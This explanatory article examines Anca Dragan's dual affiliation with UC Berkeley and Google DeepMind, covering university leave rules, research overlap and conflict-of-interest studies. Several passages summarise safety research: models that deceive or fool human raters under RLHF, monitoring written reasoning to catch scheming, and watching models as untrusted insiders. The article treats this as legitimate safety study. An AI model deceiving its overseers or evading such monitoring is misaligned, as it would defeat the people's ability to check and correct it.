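# Anca Dragan's posts at UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind, and the debate over dual affiliation in AI safety

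## What Dragan's two posts involve

Anca Dragan is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what people want. She is an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, and the head of AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, the Google company that builds the Gemini models. Holding a university post and a company post at the same time is called dual affiliation. Some professors split their working time between the two. Others take leave, usually unpaid, during which they keep the university post but give up some or all of its duties.

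In the undated biography on the *Anca Dragan* page of Underline, a site that hosts recordings of conference talks, Dragan describes herself as "currently on leave to head AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind". She also writes that she runs the InterACT Lab, her Berkeley research group on how AI systems and robots learn what people want and work with them. She says she is "still" a co-principal investigator, one of the lead researchers, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley centre for alignment research. She has therefore kept ties to Berkeley during her leave, though she does not split her working week evenly between the two posts.

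### When the leave began, and whether it continues

The best dated evidence of when Dragan started at Google DeepMind is *Optimized Misalignment* (Dragan, 2023), a short talk she gave on 9 December 2023. She told an audience of alignment researchers that she was "taking a leave" and had signed up to be the company's director for AI safety and alignment. She said she was moving because AI capabilities had increased and it was time to contribute alignment work "in industry as well". She did not name a first day, but she was in the job by 20 August 2024, when Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) described the organisation she already led in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. Both sources are consistent with a start in early 2024, but neither gives the month.

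It is less clear whether she began part-time. She spoke of a leave from the outset, which counts against the job having begun as a side post alongside a full professorship. But a leave can be partial, and she gave no percentage in the talk or the biography. In the same talk, she mentioned students who were still in her lab and introduced the technical part as "putting my Berkeley hat on". The public record does not show whether Berkeley released her from all her duties or only some.

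Dragan probably still holds both titles in late 2026, but this is inferred from pages that may be out of date. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, lists both titles on its undated profile page, *Anca Dragan*. An undated page from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, says she "runs the InterACT lab". The strongest recent evidence for the company post is her byline on a Google DeepMind announcement from September 2025, which remained when the company updated the announcement in April 2026. None of these sources indicates that she has left either job.

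### From robot arms to language models

Dragan came to alignment through robotics. Her doctorate, at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, was on legible motion planning, which means making a robot move so that a person watching can tell what it is about to do. By the end of 2023 she had been on the Berkeley faculty for eight years and had helped found the Berkeley AI Research Lab. She had also worked with Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In her biography she describes this work as six years of consulting on how to deploy a safety-critical system that relies increasingly on machine learning. An older profile on the site Roboticart, *Anca Dragan*, lists her as a Staff Research Scientist at Waymo, advising the team that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's response. Google DeepMind was therefore not her first post in the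 Alphabet group, and she had combined a professorship with company work for years before she took leave.

She has described one question as running through all of this. In the abstract of a July 2025 lecture at the machine learning conference ICML, Dragan, in *What to optimize for*, recalls an intuition from graduate school that choosing what a system should optimise is "the deeper and harder question" than how to optimise it. The 2023 talk gives a good idea of how her lab works on that question. An AI system is to maximise a reward, a number that scores outcomes, but the true reward exists only in a person's head. The system has to estimate it from what people do and say, and for that it needs a model of how people behave. The usual model treats them as noisily rational. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards a person attaches to two options, the model gives the probability of choosing A as

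exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

If the two options have equal rewards, the person is equally likely to pick either; if A is better by 2 units, the person picks it about 88% of the time. Dragan called this model useful but "completely wrong", because people err in systematic ways that it leaves out. Her group had shown theoretically that a tiny error in the model of the person, in just the wrong place, can lead to a catastrophic error in the reward that the system learns. But they had also shown that a better model of the person guarantees a better estimate of the reward if human behaviour satisfies a condition called log-concavity in the reward parameters. Dragan said that real behaviour probably does not meet this condition, though it almost does.

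This matters because the two posts cover such similar subjects. Around 2015 and 2016, her circle at Berkeley was studying how to learn rewards from people's choices between two options. That approach later became familiar as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. The duties she lists for Google DeepMind also include getting models to understand human preferences better. She draws on the same expertise in both posts, and University of California rules take particular account of that kind of overlap.

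### The work at Google DeepMind

In the 2023 talk, Dragan said her new role covered everything from the generative AI of the day "to the next one, to the one after that". According to the biography, she leads teams responsible for the safety of the current Gemini models and for making sure that safety work keeps up as the models become more capable. Their tasks range from preventing present-day harms and resisting adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave) to dealing with catastrophic risks, human oversight of models, and differences in people's values. She also said in the talk that she expected to work closely with the company's responsibility staff and to build up a larger alignment group in the San Francisco Bay Area, where she would be based.

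In August 2024, Rohin Shah and colleagues wrote that the AI Safety and Alignment organisation, which Dragan headed, had three parts. Gemini Safety did safety training for the then-current models. Voices of All in Alignment worked on techniques for handling a plurality of values and viewpoints. The AGI Safety & Alignment team worked on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Shah, a researcher who leads that team, was in its leadership group with Dragan, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the team's executive sponsor.

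The AGI team was small for a company of Google's size. A reply under the original posting of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* put it at 30 to 50 people, depending on where one draws the boundaries, after growth of 39% in 2023 and 37% in the first part of 2024. That figure excludes Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment, so it is only a minimum for the number of people under Dragan. It also excludes the responsibility staff, a separate group of roughly 90 people whom Google was moving from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

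Since 2024, safety work on present models and safety work on future ones have become less separate. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that their team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because these took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. They now think today's models are probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research for alignment progress to carry over. Part of the team works closely with the Gemini teams to get its methods into production. Shah and Farquhar do not mention Dragan or say whom the team reports to, so the 2024 description is still the latest public account of how Shah's team fits under hers.

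Dragan also writes publicly for the company. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, published in April 2025, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote that AGI could arrive "within the coming years" and described how the company was preparing for it. The September 2025 announcement concerned the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's published rules for finding and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. The framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, which are thresholds at which a model, without countermeasures, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches a relevant threshold, the company must review a safety case before launching it externally. A safety case is a detailed analysis meant to show that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level.

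*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the third version of these rules, which added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The new version also extended safety case reviews to some large internal deployments, because a model that can greatly accelerate AI research may be dangerous before any customer uses it. The April 2026 update added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, to catch less extreme risks sooner.

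Dragan co-wrote the announcement, which shows that she helps to explain and defend the company's rules on severe risk. It does not show how much of the framework she wrote, or whether she can stop a launch. Her job involves more than research, because she manages teams whose work goes into a commercial product and speaks publicly for the company on whether that product is safe.

### Conflict of commitment and conflict of interest

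Universities worry about two kinds of conflict when a professor works for a company. A conflict of commitment arises when the outside work takes time and attention that the professor owes to the university. For example, a professor might be so busy with a product launch that a doctoral student waits months for comments on a thesis chapter. A conflict of interest is a risk that an outside interest, such as pay or shares, will sway a professional judgment. A professor who owns shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest when reviewing a paper that reports a dangerous flaw in that company's model, even if the review takes one afternoon and is fair.

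Conflicts of interest and conflicts of commitment are easy to confuse because one job can create both. Samsa (2020), in *"No more than one day per week" seems simple enough*, proposes telling them apart by scale. A conflict of interest concerns the effect of a single relationship on a single action, while a conflict of commitment concerns the combined effect of all of a professor's outside relationships on the ability to do the main job. Samsa adds that the amount of money, as well as the amount of time, can create a dual loyalty that should concern an institution, which is why counting days is not enough.

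Taking leave eases a professor's conflict of commitment, because the university no longer expects the same hours. It does much less about a conflict of interest, since the professor may now draw a whole salary from the company and will later return to a job that requires independent judgment.

### What the University of California allows

Dragan's terms with Berkeley are private, and nothing below describes them. The university's general rules are public and show what it ordinarily expects.

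As a basic principle, the University of California Regents' *Regents Policy 7303* bars employees from giving time they owe the university to private purposes, and from outside employment that interferes with their duties. Unpaid leave changes how much time a professor owes. Under the University of California's *Leaves of Absence/Other Leaves Without Pay* (2025), chancellors, who head the campuses, may grant it for "good cause". The examples include service to non-profit organisations, entrepreneurship, a visiting appointment elsewhere and professional development. A salaried job at a large company is not among them, but the list is explicitly open-ended. If the leave involves an outside organisation, the test is whether it will enhance what the professor contributes to the university afterwards.

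Such a leave may last up to one year and generally ends by 30 June of the academic year in which it is granted. The university may renew it by up to a year at a time, "but not indefinitely", and normally does so only for faculty with tenure or the equivalent security of employment. There is no maximum number of renewals. For example, a professor who started an unpaid leave in January 2024 and was still away in December 2026 would, on the usual calendar, be on a third renewal. Each time, the campus would have had to consider the effect on the department's teaching, research and service. Dragan does not specify in the talk or the biography which type of leave she took, so this rule alone does not establish her timetable.

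Campuses may also differ in how strictly they interpret the systemwide rule. UCSF's *FAQs for HSCP members Leaves of Absence Without Pay* (2024), guidance for health sciences faculty at the San Francisco campus, rules out using an entrepreneurship leave as a "trial" period while deciding whether to resign for a job in industry. That guidance does not bind Berkeley, but it illustrates the systemwide rule's assumption that the professor will return.

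Professors on unpaid leave remain university employees, and the rules on outside work continue to apply to them. The University of California's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Activities of Faculty Members* (2020) sorts outside activities into three categories:

| Category | Examples | What the professor must do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Outside employment; an executive or managerial post; founding a company | Get the chancellor's approval beforehand and report the activity every year |
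| II | Consulting; serving on an outside board of directors | Report the activity every year |
| III | Reviewing manuscripts; speaking at academic conferences | Neither |

Category I is the strictest because it covers work that draws on the expertise the university hired the professor for, or that demands a large commitment. Approval generally lasts one fiscal year and never more than five. Faculty on academic-year appointments may spend up to 39 days a year on Categories I and II combined, and those on fiscal-year appointments up to 48. Professors on unpaid leave are exempt from the day limit but still need approval and must report annually. The limit still applies to professors on sabbatical or other paid leave, which makes sense because the university is still paying for their time.

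The university has since revised this policy, with a deadline of 1 July 2024 for implementing the changes. Outside employment stayed in Category I, according to the University of California's *Issuance of Revisions to Academic Personnel Manual Section 025* (2023). Compensation now includes in-kind contributions, such as equipment, laboratory space, or students supported by an outside source, a change that could matter for a lab whose head works at a company.

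University rules require a professor who supervises a student, or expects to, to get approval before involving that student in outside work, paid or unpaid, and the student's part in it must not affect how the professor grades or evaluates the student elsewhere. A Berkeley professor who wanted a doctoral student to help with a company project would need that approval even while on leave. The systemwide leave rule has no provision on who supervises doctoral students during an absence. It deals with temporary cover for the professor's work in general and does not forbid a professor on leave from continuing to advise, so the students' supervision will depend on campus practice and on what the professor and the department agree.

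According to UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual*, which summarises the systemwide policy for that campus, the annual reports on outside work are open to public inspection. If Berkeley treats them the same way, a request for Dragan's reports since 2023–24 could show what outside work she has declared, though not necessarily the terms of her leave.

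## The case for holding both posts

Under University of California policy, professors on leave are asked what they will bring back to campus. Defenders of dual affiliation also argue that a professor's university research improves the company's work, that the company offers things no university can, and that a professor with a post to return to can risk disagreeing with an employer.

### Research that carries over

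Dragan argues this from her own career. In the abstract of her 2025 ICML lecture, she writes that what she learned in her Berkeley lab "is coming in handy" in making Gemini a useful and safe collaborator. She drew the same connection before she moved to DeepMind. Brown, in *AI agents that do what we want*, reports her October 2023 talk at Berkeley on how robotics lessons about training and reinforcement can apply to large language models. In *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, Dragan writes that the reward models behind language models fail to capture what people value, partly because they pick up other features that are easier to learn and partly because they misinterpret human feedback. She also discussed why alignment matters with the presenter Hannah Fry in *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast.

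The line of work starts with a robot that does not know its goal. Suppose it is helping someone tidy a kitchen and does not know whether a mug belongs on the shelf or the table, so it gives each a 50% chance. If the right place is worth 2 units more to the person than the wrong one, the noisily rational model again gives an 88% chance that the person moves towards it. When the person moves towards the shelf, the robot's estimate for the shelf rises to 88%. A second move towards the shelf raises it to about 98%, and a move back towards the table returns it to 88%. Since the robot never becomes certain, it has a reason to watch for corrections and to ask before doing anything hard to undo.

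Her group then began to use more kinds of evidence about what people want. In the 2023 talk, Dragan credited a student with treating even a reward that a person had written down as evidence of what they wanted, rather than as the definition of it. Another kind of evidence was comparisons between two options, which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses. For a chatbot, annotators pick the better of two answers to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

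RLHF kept the comparisons from the robotics work but largely dropped the robot's uncertainty about its goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model trained with RLHF has little incentive to ask a clarifying question, and that an answer that fools the annotators is rewarded as much as a good one. Dragan and her seven co-authors list UC Berkeley as their only affiliation, although she was already leading her organisation at Google DeepMind when the paper appeared in April 2025.

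Laidlaw and colleagues try to restore the AI assistant's uncertainty about what a person wants by using an assistance game, in which the two share one reward but only the person knows what it is. The assistant gains nothing by fooling the person, because its score depends on the person's true goal and not on their approval. In the Minecraft version, the assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The score rises by one point for each correct block and falls by one for each wrong block.

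A standard learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost it points. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and a separate search procedure, adapted from DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, uses those predictions to plan the assistant's actions. Working with a simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard algorithm, and cut the builder's own actions from 200 to 158. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for the human expert.

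One result bears directly on Dragan's complaint that the usual model of people is wrong. After five minutes, a simulated builder that was approximately noisily rational had finished 96% of a house, while real people had finished 42%. A simulated builder that combined imitation of real players with planning had finished 44%, and builders of that kind generally produced the best assistants. The paper includes no test on a language model, though Laidlaw and colleagues sketch one in which one language model would play the user and another would judge whether the task got done. They also did not compare their assistant with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to the game.

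The company work from the same month is a different kind of document. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out a research plan. All 30 authors did the work at Google DeepMind. Dragan's name comes last and is not among the 23 marked as core contributors, so the author list does not reveal how much of the plan is hers. It sorts severe risks into four areas:

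- misuse, where a user sets out to cause harm
- misalignment, where the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent
- mistakes, where the system does not know that its actions will cause harm
- structural risks, which arise from the interplay of many people, organisations and systems

The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, the company tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, if it does, tries to prevent bad actors from reaching them. To address misalignment, it tries to train the model well, using AI to help human overseers judge work they could not check alone. In case this fails, it also limits the model's access and monitors it as a security team would monitor an untrusted insider.

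The Berkeley paper and the company plan overlap somewhat. Both address the risk of people approving what they cannot properly check, and the plan gives uncertainty estimation a supporting role. But Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they favoured measures that fit easily into existing training over approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees that might come too late. That preference puts a proposal to replace RLHF at a disadvantage. The 2030 date also marks a shift for Dragan. In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, when she listed only her Berkeley post, she had written that she was "highly skeptical" of reaching general AI "anytime soon".

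Her later writing for DeepMind is further from robotics. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued for monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The paper lists only Google DeepMind as Dragan's affiliation, though it lists another author under both Berkeley and an outside organisation. In 2026 she and Rohin Shah wrote *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, which urges developers to preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning so that they can watch for scheming and deception. Shah and Farquhar explain that a model can give a misleading account of an easy task but needs the written steps to solve a hard one, so those steps may be informative. This argument draws little on the idea of inferring rewards from behaviour.

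So Dragan has brought a research problem from one post to the other, but it is harder to find a method that moved the same way after 2024. Ideas also spread without anyone holding two posts, as learning from comparisons did before she joined Google DeepMind. Former students can carry ideas too, and her Underline biography lists DeepMind, Waymo and Meta among the places hers have gone. A defender of dual affiliation could answer that papers convey results but not the judgment to see which errors matter in a new setting. That is plausible, but the evidence in this case is mostly Dragan's own word.

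### Models, computing power and products

Laidlaw and colleagues designed their Minecraft game partly so that academic labs could afford to train agents in it. Defenders of dual affiliation say professors should not be limited to what academic labs can afford. Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made that case in 2018, when the company was hiring professors part-time for its research group, Facebook AI Research.

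In a post published by Facebook (2018), LeCun wrote that these professors could keep teaching, advising students and publishing, much as professors of medicine, law and business combine two jobs. Their students would gain access to large-scale computing. Facebook would support some doctoral students and was giving "millions" to the universities it hired from, so professors would have less fundraising to do. LeCun also appealed to the company's self-interest, and Vanian (2018) quotes him as saying it "would be stupid" to open a lab beside a university and then "kill the pipeline" of students. According to GeekWire, he told reporters that Facebook took only one or two people from each university and was "not too possessive" about intellectual property.

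LeCun did not recommend a particular division of time in these statements, but he spent 80% of his own at Facebook, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). The 50-50 split discussed at the time came from a critic, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Etzioni told GeekWire he believed Facebook had first offered University of Washington faculty an 80% arrangement, which he thought would have left them no time for their educational duties. LeCun's claim that teaching and advising continue is much easier to accept if professors spend half their time at the university than if they spend a fifth of it there.

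The best numbers on what a company adds to a professor's research come from *I, Google* (Yue, 2023). Daniel Yue, then at Harvard Business School, searched publication records and found 3,965 AI researchers who had listed both a company and a university on the same paper. He then collected about 78,000 records of papers they wrote in the years when they held both affiliations. Because companies hire people who are already highly cited, Yue compared papers by the same researcher in the same year, some written mainly with university colleagues and others mainly with company colleagues. He also controlled for the university involved and for the size and experience of the team.

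| Papers compared | Citation advantage with company involvement |
|---|---|
| All papers at top AI conferences | 202% (115 citations against 38) |
| Papers by dual-affiliated researchers, no controls | 71% (41 against 24) |
| Same researcher, same year, with controls | 12% to 44%, adjusted for field |

A fair comparison removes most of the raw gap, but what remains is still large. The range reflects different statistical models. Company involvement also raised a paper's chance of being among the 5% most cited by 54%, and the advantage grew with the amount of research the company published. Yue takes this as a sign that company resources, such as data, computing power and engineers, outweigh the constraints companies impose.

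Yue calls the result a conditional correlation. Researchers may save their most promising ideas for the company team, or the company may block weak or awkward papers, and either would produce a gap without the company improving anything. The citation figures cover only papers from before 2018, and most of the researchers held both affiliations for a single year. The study does not follow what happened to their students or their teaching. It counts researchers as dual-affiliated only if they list both employers on one paper, so neither *AssistanceZero* nor the AGI safety plan would qualify Dragan.

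Yue's finding about topics may matter more to a safety researcher than the finding about citations. When working with company colleagues, the same people were more likely to study computer science, engineering and language processing, and less likely to study problems from medicine, biochemistry or physics. According to Yue, a company does most for science when its interests already match the researcher's. That probably applies to work on stopping users from misusing a chatbot, but probably not to work that might show a product should not ship. Citation counts would not show whether work of the second kind was missing.

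Other research is mixed. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) also found that papers from all-industry teams tend to attract more attention. But *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, an analysis of publication records, found that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry. These findings can both be true. Yue compared two sets of papers from one year, whereas the hoarding study followed people across a career move, and companies tend to recruit people at a high point that few would sustain anywhere. Researchers may also benefit from company resources only while they keep a university post, which would favour dual posts, though none of these studies tests this.

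Influence over products is harder to count. Shah and Farquhar report that their team helped add probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, to Gemini's defences against misuse. This meant changing many parts of Google's systems. They also worked with Google's security teams to monitor AI agents used inside the company. No outside professor could have done either without the company's cooperation. This is the team's own account, however, and Shah acknowledges limits to this influence. He told Wiblin in an interview that a single production model has to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints at once, and that a change meant to improve safety can interfere with the others in ways nobody foresaw.

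A more basic difficulty with this argument is that a full-time employee gets the same models, computing power and access to products as a professor on leave. Company resources are a good reason for a safety researcher to work at a company, but they do not explain why the researcher should also keep a university post.

### A post to return to

One argument is that a university post makes a safety researcher more independent. A researcher who objects to a launch may have to choose between keeping quiet and losing a salary. One with tenure at a university can resign from the company and still have a job, and a manager who knows this has more reason to listen, even if the researcher never threatens to leave.

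This argument has little documented support so far. No published study appears to compare how often professors on leave and their colleagues dissent or resign. Yue notes that senior AI researchers can negotiate terms that preserve their teaching, advising and freedom to choose topics, but he attributes their bargaining power to scarcity, which would help a famous researcher without a professorship just as much.

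LeCun's career is the most visible example, though it fits the argument only loosely. When he joined Facebook in 2013, he told the NYU Center for Data Science that he would still teach and keep his lab, students and postdocs. The arrangement lasted until November 2025, when he left Meta (formerly Facebook) to found his own company. Meta had cut about 600 AI jobs the month before, and Smith (2025) read the planned departure as a sign of fundamental disagreement over the path to AGI and the role of research. Since leaving, he has criticized the industry more openly, according to DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’ is marching*. He is still a professor at New York University and is executive chairman of the new company, AMI Labs, according to Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*.

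He left over a disagreement and had a professorship to fall back on, but he also had a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and could raise money for a company. He didn't cut ties with Meta entirely, as he said it would be a partner of the new company, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. The dispute was about which research would lead to advanced AI, so we can infer little from it about how a safety researcher would fare in trying to stop a release.

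A professor who agrees to a company's ordinary publication review is also bound by it like any other employee, even with a secure post elsewhere. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. The prospect of review shaped which projects people were willing to start, and projects that are never started leave no record of disagreement. Practice may differ between companies and periods. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor working at Facebook, told Axios in 2018 that researchers there could publish results that reflected badly on their employer.

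Dragan's public writing does not settle how free she is to disagree with Google. The DeepMind Institute states that its essays should not be read as Google's official view, which gives her some freedom to differ. But her essay with Shah defends a kind of monitoring that her own organisation already promotes, so it was little test of that freedom. In a harder case, the two arguments for holding both posts would conflict. The Berkeley chair is meant to make it easier to leave Google, but by leaving she would lose the influence over Gemini that was a reason for going there. The more a safety researcher values that influence, the less a Berkeley chair makes it easy to leave.

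## The case against holding both posts

In response to Facebook's hiring of professors in 2018, the computer science professors Benjamin Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros published an essay called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". Recht and Efros were Dragan's colleagues at Berkeley. According to Axios, the essay argued that dual affiliation harms students and hinders research and innovation. Its target was the arrangement Facebook was promoting, in which professors split their week between the university and the company. Dragan took leave instead, which addresses some of these objections but makes others more serious.

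The critics whom Axios interviewed preferred that companies fund academic research through endowed chairs, fellowships and grants, which would leave professors at their universities.

### Students and departments

A professor who also works for a company has less time to teach and advise, and some students may lose more than others. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (Patel, Rexford and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with senior academics, people in industry and government officials. It reported that professors had commonly spent one day a week and the summer on company work, but that joint appointments now often took half the week or even four days. Patel and colleagues knew of students who quietly complained that they saw too little of their adviser because their own work wasn't related to the company's problems. They also heard that some students had come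 to think less of academic research after seeing their professors immersed in industry. These are anecdotes, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no detailed measurements.

Gofman and Jin measured one kind of loss in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024. Using LinkedIn profiles, they identified 211 tenured or tenure-track AI professors at North American universities who joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018. Google and DeepMind together hired 22 of them, and Berkeley was among the three universities that lost the most professors. Gofman and Jin then studied 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found 432 AI start-ups.

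Universities that lost more tenured AI professors later produced fewer founders, and those founders' start-ups raised less money. A departure rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 5% fewer founders. When the tenured professors had left four to six years before a founder graduated, a one-standard-deviation rise in departures was associated with a 20% drop in early funding, or about $1.66 million. For the funding result, one standard deviation means losing 1.2% of the AI faculty each year for three years, or roughly one professor in 28 over that period.

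Gofman and Jin conclude that students missed out on specialised knowledge. The effect came mainly from professors who left before the students enrolled and so never taught them. Founders of other information technology start-ups showed no similar decline, so a general problem with the university or its city is unlikely to explain the effect. The affected universities also attracted no fewer doctoral students with prestigious fellowships. The evidence is indirect, because Gofman and Jin could not observe what anyone learned. Founding a start-up is also a poor stand-in for doing good safety research.

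A professor on leave may go on advising students and may come back, while one who resigns has no further duty to them. But resignation frees a position for the university to fill, whereas the department cannot permanently replace a professor on leave. Gofman and Jin's 211 cases include 70 professors who kept their university affiliation, and their main estimates pool these with the 141 who left completely. The estimates therefore don't show whether leave does as much harm as departure, or any harm at all.

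If Gofman and Jin are right about lost knowledge, how much students lose depends on what the professor still does for them. Someone who takes a two-year master's degree while a professor is away for three years misses that professor's courses, just as if the professor had resigned. A doctoral student in the professor's lab may lose much less. In Dragan's case, this suggests that students who might have met her only in a classroom have the most to lose.

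Universities can reduce the problems with advising. UIDP, an organisation that works on university-company partnerships, says joint employment can benefit students, universities and companies. UIDP's *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024) describes safeguards at the University of Washington, including limits on partial leave and an extra faculty adviser for students. Berkeley can probably provide a second adviser in alignment more easily than most universities, because its Center for Human-Compatible AI has other lead researchers besides Dragan. But a second adviser would be less help to a student who came to Berkeley specifically to work with her.

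### Colleagues who work for rival companies

The effects may also reach other professors, particularly those who also work for AI companies. *When colleagues compete outside the firm* (Grohsjean, Piezunka and Mickeler, 2024) studies colleagues who also belong to competing outside organisations. It uses men's professional football because passes record cooperation and chance partly decides which national teams meet. Lionel Messi and Ivan Rakitić, for example, were teammates at Barcelona but played against each other for Argentina and Croatia at the 2018 World Cup.

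Grohsjean and colleagues compared passes between club teammates in the seasons before and after that World Cup, across Europe's top five leagues. They treated each direction of passing between two teammates as a separate pairing. In 142 pairings, the players had faced each other at the tournament, and in the comparison group of 842, both players had taken part but their national teams had not met. Afterward, passes between teammates who had been opponents fell by about 11% relative to the comparison group.

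The drop was larger when the passer had only one citizenship, which Grohsjean and colleagues treat as a sign of stronger attachment to the national team. It was also larger for players who had played against each other than for pairs whose national teams had met without both of them playing. This fits their explanation that people who identify with competing organisations start to see each other as rivals. A second comparison, with teammates who had not gone to the World Cup, gave a similar result.

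This effect may be weaker in a computer science department, because Grohsjean and colleagues expect it only where people identify strongly with the outside organisation and the competition is intense. Two professors who work for Google and Meta may feel much less rivalry than two footballers at a World Cup. But the professors may have promised their employers not to discuss unreleased work, which would give them a reason to hold back that footballers lack. Patel and colleagues found that even professors who worked for a company only one day a week were signing contracts with non-disclosure and non-compete terms.

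A department whose professors work for rival AI companies could therefore see less collaboration, though the 11% figure doesn't show how much less. This would be a particular problem in safety research, where a flaw found in one company's model is often worth looking for in another's. The loss would be smaller for a professor on full leave, who already collaborates less with the department day to day.

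### Independence of judgment

People give weight to a professor's opinion on whether an AI system is safe partly because they assume the professor has no stake in the answer. A company post undermines that assumption. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) counts any academic with a company affiliation as having a conflict of interest, but notes that having a conflict does not mean acting on it.

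*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on whether people can set such a conflict aside if they try. In the first, 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm in the United States read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The cases were hypothetical, so no auditor stood to lose a client.

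The second experiment measured private beliefs as well as public statements. Participants played the buyer and seller of a company, each with an adviser. The advisers first reported the company's value to their clients. They then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Yet the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

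The advisers knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

Money does not seem to have been the main cause. Some advisers earned a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for future business from the client. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations. In the third experiment every adviser earned the same flat fee, and there was still a gap between the sellers' side, at $16.5 million, and the buyers' side, at $11.3 million. Each experiment had only 56 advisers spread over six conditions, so a modest effect of pay could have gone unnoticed. But people evidently can favour the side they work for without any financial reason.

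This weakens the argument that a Berkeley chair protects Dragan's independence. A job to return to helps a researcher who privately thinks a launch is unsafe and is afraid to say so, but not one whose private view has already shifted towards the company's. If the affiliation itself causes that shift, giving up shares or bonuses would not fully solve the problem either.

The comparison has limits. Moore and colleagues assigned most of their participants a side for a short exercise, whereas a safety team's job is to find faults in its own company's models, and its members may take pride in finding them. But Dragan also explains the company's safety rules to the public. And when Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before a launch, someone has to decide whether the argument is good enough, which is similar to what the auditors did.

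All of this would also apply to a Google employee with no university post. A professor poses the added risk that listeners may mistake a company view for an independent one. Patel and colleagues raise this concern and recommend that professors disclose all their affiliations whenever they present work, as medical researchers more often do. Dragan's publications do not consistently do this, since the Minecraft paper names only her Berkeley post and the company papers name only her Google DeepMind one.

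Authors often list only the institution where they did the work, and there is no sign that Dragan hid either job. The Minecraft paper also criticised a training method that is standard in the industry, which hardly favoured her employer. Still, a reader judging that criticism might have wanted to know that one of the authors led safety work at an AI company.

Defenders can fairly reply that keeping professors out of company posts would not make the field independent. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) looked for past or present financial ties, including research funding and employment, between large technology companies and 267 computer science professors working on AI. It found ties for 125 professors and none for 23, and could not determine whether the other 119 had any. Among the 148 whose status was known, 84% had ties. A salary is a stronger tie than a research grant, but Dragan's post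 is at least public, while outsiders could not tell whether those 119 professors had ties at all.

Independence also concerns which questions researchers ask. Simon DeDeo, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, gave Axios the example of social media. An academic might ask how it changes the way people think, while a company might ask whether people who post sad things then use its product for longer. Yue also found a shift in topics among dual-affiliated researchers. Patel and colleagues worry that this shift could spread to students if a company expects a professor to steer the lab towards its product needs and deadlines. In Dragan's case, the Minecraft paper is some evidence against this, since its proposal to replace the industry's usual training method is far from a product.

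### What Google controls

A company can also limit what its researchers publish. Patel and colleagues found that some company agreements restrict what professors may disclose, and that university rules often conflict with them. Dragan's contract with Google is private, so outsiders cannot know what she needs permission to publish, or whether her Berkeley post got her better terms than her colleagues.

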